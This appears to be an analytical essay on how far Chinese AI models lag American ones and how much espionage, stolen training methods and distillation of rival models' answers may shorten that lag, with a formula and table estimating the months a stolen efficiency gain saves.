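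Even general indexes give different results, because they weight skills differently. The two that gave such different lags for Kimi K3 in July also show different trends. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but would never catch up on Epoch's. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, found a lag of 4.4 months when it compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla also calculated that open models are improving faster than closed ones. The published trends are too short, and depend too much on the choice of index, to settle who will be ahead in two years.

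All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level can be quite different. In July scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview around late December, eight and a half months after its April launch, but K3 was only about five months behind by the first measure. The two figures differ because Mythos Preview was an unusually large step. Companies also use models before they launch them, and Anthropic's staff had been able to use Mythos Preview for six weeks before its launch. The lag between the two countries' in-house models may therefore be longer than any public comparison shows.

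Two models with the same score may need very different amounts of hardware. Mozilla's setup for running Kimi K3 requires at least 64 accelerators, and the best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top score on its chart. A country with few chips can run fewer copies of a large model, so its practical disadvantage is larger than its lag in test scores.

### How much time a stolen secret saves

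Suppose that better methods make training more efficient by a factor g each year. After t years, a company needs only 1/g^t as many chips to train an equally good model. A stolen secret that cuts the compute needed by a factor k brings the same gain at once, so the time it saves is the t for which g^t = k:

time saved in years = ln k ÷ ln g

If g is 3 and k is 2, the answer is 0.693 ÷ 1.099 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. A company that steals a method for halving its training compute therefore gains the equivalent of seven or eight months of ordinary progress.

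EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites Epoch AI's estimate that efficiency doubles every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. So g is about 2.8, and the interval runs from 1.8 to 5.3. The table applies all three rates to gains of different sizes.

| Gain from the secret | k | Months saved if efficiency doubles every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
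|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising utilisation from 40% to 44% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| ByteDance's improvement on Megatron-LM | 1.34 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Halving the compute needed | 2 | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| Cutting it to a tenth | 10 | 47 | 27 | 17 |

A stolen secret saves less time when the whole field is moving faster. Epoch's estimate uses models up to 2023, and METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR measured what the models could do, which also depends on compute, so its result doesn't give a new value for g. But if efficiency did now double every four months, a secret that halved the compute needed would save only four months.

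The formula also assumes that the company's compute stays the same. A secret saves less time for a company that is buying more chips, because it would have reached the same performance sooner anyway. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. If methods also improve threefold a year, the combined annual gain is 3 × 4.1 = 12.3-fold, and a twofold secret saves ln 2 ÷ ln 12.3 = 0.28 years, or 3.3 months. The same secret saves 7.6 months for a company that cannot get more chips. Export controls therefore make each stolen method more valuable to the companies they restrict.

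### One theft and a steady leak

A stolen secret gives the thief an advantage only until the thief would have learned it anyway. Suppose a Chinese company normally learns each American method a year after its discovery, by reading about it or working it out. If better methods triple efficiency every year, the company is a third as efficient as its American rival.

Suppose a country learns of its rival's discoveries a year late, and on 1 January it steals everything the rival knows. It catches up that day, but it does not learn what the rival discovers on 2 January until a year later. By the following January it is a year behind again, as it would have been without the theft.

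If a spy passes on each of the rival's new methods after three months, the company stays three months behind for as long as the spy is in place. It is then 76% as efficient as its rival instead of 33%, which is equivalent to having 2.3 times the compute. If the rival catches the spy, the company learns nothing new for nine months, and its lag grows back to a year.

Neither kind of theft can put the company ahead, because a copy is never newer than the original and a stolen method takes time to use. The company can overtake its rival only by developing ideas the rival doesn't have. Theft can make that less likely if it displaces research, as the Stasi's spying did in East Germany.

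The effects of some thefts last longer than this simple model predicts. CXMT saved perhaps one to three years by using Samsung's recipe, and by the time the recipe was out of date, the company had a factory, customers and engineers who could develop the next process. A stolen model that could do AI research might also help the thief build its successor. In both cases, the effect lasts only if the thief uses what it stole to become able to make progress without stealing again.

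### Competing with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Epoch AI considered three ways in which companies with a tenth of their rivals' compute might keep up: inventing better methods, copying rivals' ideas, and using rivals' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the company with less compute more than its rival. If both become twice as efficient, the rival still has ten times the compute.

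Poorer companies have some advantages in invention, but not clearly more than richer ones. Having fewer chips pushes the poorer companies to use them more efficiently, as DeepSeek did, and they lose less if a risky training run fails. But AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so the richer ones can test more ideas. They also pay junior researchers more, about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. That is still about twice as much after adjusting for local prices. Epoch points out that modern large language models and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google.

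Copying ideas is often quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Still, a company that learned of a new method on the day of its release would need about three months to train a model with it, while its rivals improved theirs. American companies can also use the methods DeepSeek publishes.

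Theft is a faster way to copy, and the thief learns the secret while the victim gains nothing, so a stolen idea does more to close a gap than a published one. But some evidence suggests that Chinese companies are not simply following stolen instructions. MiniMax and Z.AI still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. A company with a rival's complete recipe would need some experiments to adapt it, but probably not that many.

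Epoch thinks using rivals' models helps most, because distillation probably cuts the compute needed several-fold. It concludes that compute matters most for competing at the frontier, and that companies with a tenth as much will probably not catch up completely. It did not expect the gap between the two countries to narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie of Z.AI has said the gap may be widening.

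Heffernan reports a more precise estimate from the Institute for Progress, which put the American advantage in training compute at about 16-fold. That would imply a lead of about 13 months without distillation. The institute put the actual lead at around 6.5 months and attributed the difference to distillation. The growth rates above give almost the same expected lead, since ln 16 ÷ ln 12.3 = 1.1 years, or 13.3 months. A lead of 6.5 months would imply a compute advantage of only about four-fold. Something has therefore made Chinese companies' compute about four times as effective as the calculation predicts.

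Stolen methods can't easily explain a lag shorter than about 13 months, because the calculation behind that figure already assumes that both sides have equally good methods. Chinese companies would still be that far behind if they learned every American method the day it was discovered. Distillation, which trains a model on a rival model's answers, can shorten the lag further because those answers contain the results of compute that the rival has already paid for.

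Several other things could also explain the factor of four. DeepSeek's own methods may be more efficient than those of some American companies. Chinese developers may concentrate on the skills that the indexes measure, and American companies hold back some of their strongest models. The size of the compute advantage is also uncertain. If it were tenfold, the expected lag would be 11 months and the unexplained factor would be about 2.6. Distillation probably accounts for only part of the factor, so half the expected lag is better treated as an upper limit on its effect.

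### The rival judgements

American security agencies give theft the largest role. According to CNN, they alleged in September that distillation is the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' model development and that the companies use it to save money and reach the market sooner. The second claim is easier to defend because it requires only that answers from American models be cheaper or quicker to get than the alternatives.

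Other Western officials stress the scale of Chinese intelligence work. A European agency estimates that about 600,000 people work on intelligence and security for the Chinese state, Mint reported. In 2023 the FBI said that China-backed hackers outnumbered its own cyber staff by at least 50 to one. The effort is large, but many of the 600,000 presumably watch people inside China, and a large collection of secrets may contain few useful ones. If spying worked as well as some officials fear, it should have helped China catch up in chips, which remain one of the country's biggest weaknesses even after it spent well over $100 billion on the effort.

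Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, claimed in 2025 that espionage had brought China level with the United States in algorithms. The two may be roughly level, since DeepSeek's and Moonshot's methods are good enough for Americans to adopt. But China could have caught up by reading papers, and no public case shows a Chinese company training a model with a method it stole from an American company. Even if espionage did make the two countries' algorithms equal, China would still be about 13 months behind.

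Chinese officials credit self-reliance for the country's progress in AI. Their best evidence is the research Chinese companies have published, which other teams have tested and used. The officials' claim is harder to reconcile with South Korea's convictions of former Samsung employees for helping CXMT, or with DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips to train its best-known models.

Nathan Lambert is the most prominent researcher who thinks theft is secondary. In Interconnects, he described Kimi K3 as a case of a Chinese company scaling up what the whole field already knew how to do, from data and architecture to training environments. He also wrote there that leading American companies pay enormous sums for new training environments and datasets, which followers, often Chinese, later buy at a steep discount. Discussions of espionage usually miss this lawful route. An outsider would see Chinese models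 improve at the same tasks as American ones a few months later, which is also what distillation or spying would produce.

Lambert's explanation fits the details of individual models better than the agencies' does. The agencies may have classified evidence that would change this assessment, but they have published much more about the number of requests to American models than about how much the answers helped. For now, the Institute for Progress's estimate is a reasonable upper limit, and Lambert's view is a plausible account of most of the rest.

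### Chips, system software and models

Theft has probably had its most lasting effect in chipmaking, but so far it has done little to close the gap in compute. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

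Epoch AI also calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China made in 2028, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia. But Nvidia is likely to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, so Huawei's output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Stolen manufacturing secrets would probably add less. If Korean secrets tripled the amount of usable HBM that China made, Huawei's output would rise from about 1% of Nvidia's to 3%. That would help Huawei a great deal but hardly change the balance between the two countries.

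CXMT's head start will matter more in the next few years than it has until now, because Huawei has relied heavily on foreign memory and will need a domestic supplier more as its stocks run down. Epoch AI reported that after Washington tightened the controls on Nvidia's H20, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least by the chips' rated speed.

Hardware that reached China despite export controls has added more to its present compute than stolen know-how has. The smuggled Nvidia chips and the TSMC chips that probably went to Huawei have each added more than any known theft of a design or recipe.

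In system software, theft seems to have changed very little. The recipient of Google's documents never had a known product, while ByteDance built a better system from code that Nvidia had published. Even perfect software could give a company that already uses 40% of its chips' capacity at most a 2.5-fold gain. Reaching ByteDance's 55% would save that company less than four months if efficiency doubles every eight months. Companies that train on Huawei's chips may have more to gain, because DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems when it tried. Documents about how Google makes thousands of its own chips work together could be more useful to these companies than the known case suggests.

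For models, the main effect comes from distillation, which has probably saved Chinese companies a few months. Stolen weights could help more for a short time, but nobody has confirmed a theft of weights from a frontier company. The effect of stolen research ideas is the hardest to judge, because a laboratory that received one would look much like a laboratory that had thought of it. Under the formula, even a single idea that halved the compute needed for training would have saved a Chinese company between three and eight months, depending on how fast its compute was growing.

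### Natural tests

The best evidence would come from seeing how Chinese companies do when they lose access to American know-how, or how similar companies do with full access to it. Amazon can hire freely in Silicon Valley and is one of five companies that together own about 71% of the world's AI compute. Yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the best closed models when it came out, HeadTopics reports. The Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-R1 were 95 and 130 days behind at release, and Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024. So a Chinese company can get closer to the frontier than a much richer American one, and closeness alone is poor evidence of theft. The comparison also suggests that compute doesn't help much unless a company has the skill and the will to use it for a leading model, although Amazon may have put fewer resources into Ergo.

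The lag does not appear to have shrunk as distillation grew. Epoch put the average lag of open models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026, when several of the largest alleged campaigns were under way. This suggests that distillation was not transforming Chinese models, but American progress also sped up, so the lag might have grown more without distillation.

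The Artificial Analysis index gives a different impression. scaling01 found that Chinese companies had been improving faster than American ones on it since some time between August and October 2025, and considered whether this marked the start of large-scale distillation. scaling01 had little confidence in this method, with good reason, because following is easier than leading, the index tests skills that reinforcement learning readily improves, and the comparison selected the two fastest-growing Chinese companies.

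Open models lag further behind in cybersecurity than in general, which could be because American companies limit the help their models give with hacking, leaving less for a distiller to collect. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cybersecurity when it came out, but still well below the strongest closed American ones. However, open models have about as long a lag in assembling furniture from photographs, which no company restricts, so Chinese developers may just have put less work into both.

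The clearest test of how much Chinese companies depend on extracting answers from American models began only in October, when Anthropic made it much harder to extract its models' reasoning. Z.AI's next flagship model then fell behind schedule. If Chinese companies depended on steady extraction, their lag at each new release should now grow by up to a month every month, until it reaches the level they can sustain without American answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published it in November, but this doesn't settle the matter, because Moonshot must have done most of the training before the new safeguards took effect.

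The next flagship models from Z.AI and Moonshot will provide more evidence. A lag of two to four months at release would suggest that the companies can manage well without distillation, while a lag of six months or more would support the agencies' view. However, the American limits on renting chips abroad took effect within weeks of the safeguards, so either could cause a longer lag. The best way to separate the two effects would be to compare companies that rented much of their compute abroad with companies that trained mainly on chips in China. If the lag grows by the same amount for both groups, the more likely cause is the loss of answers from American models.
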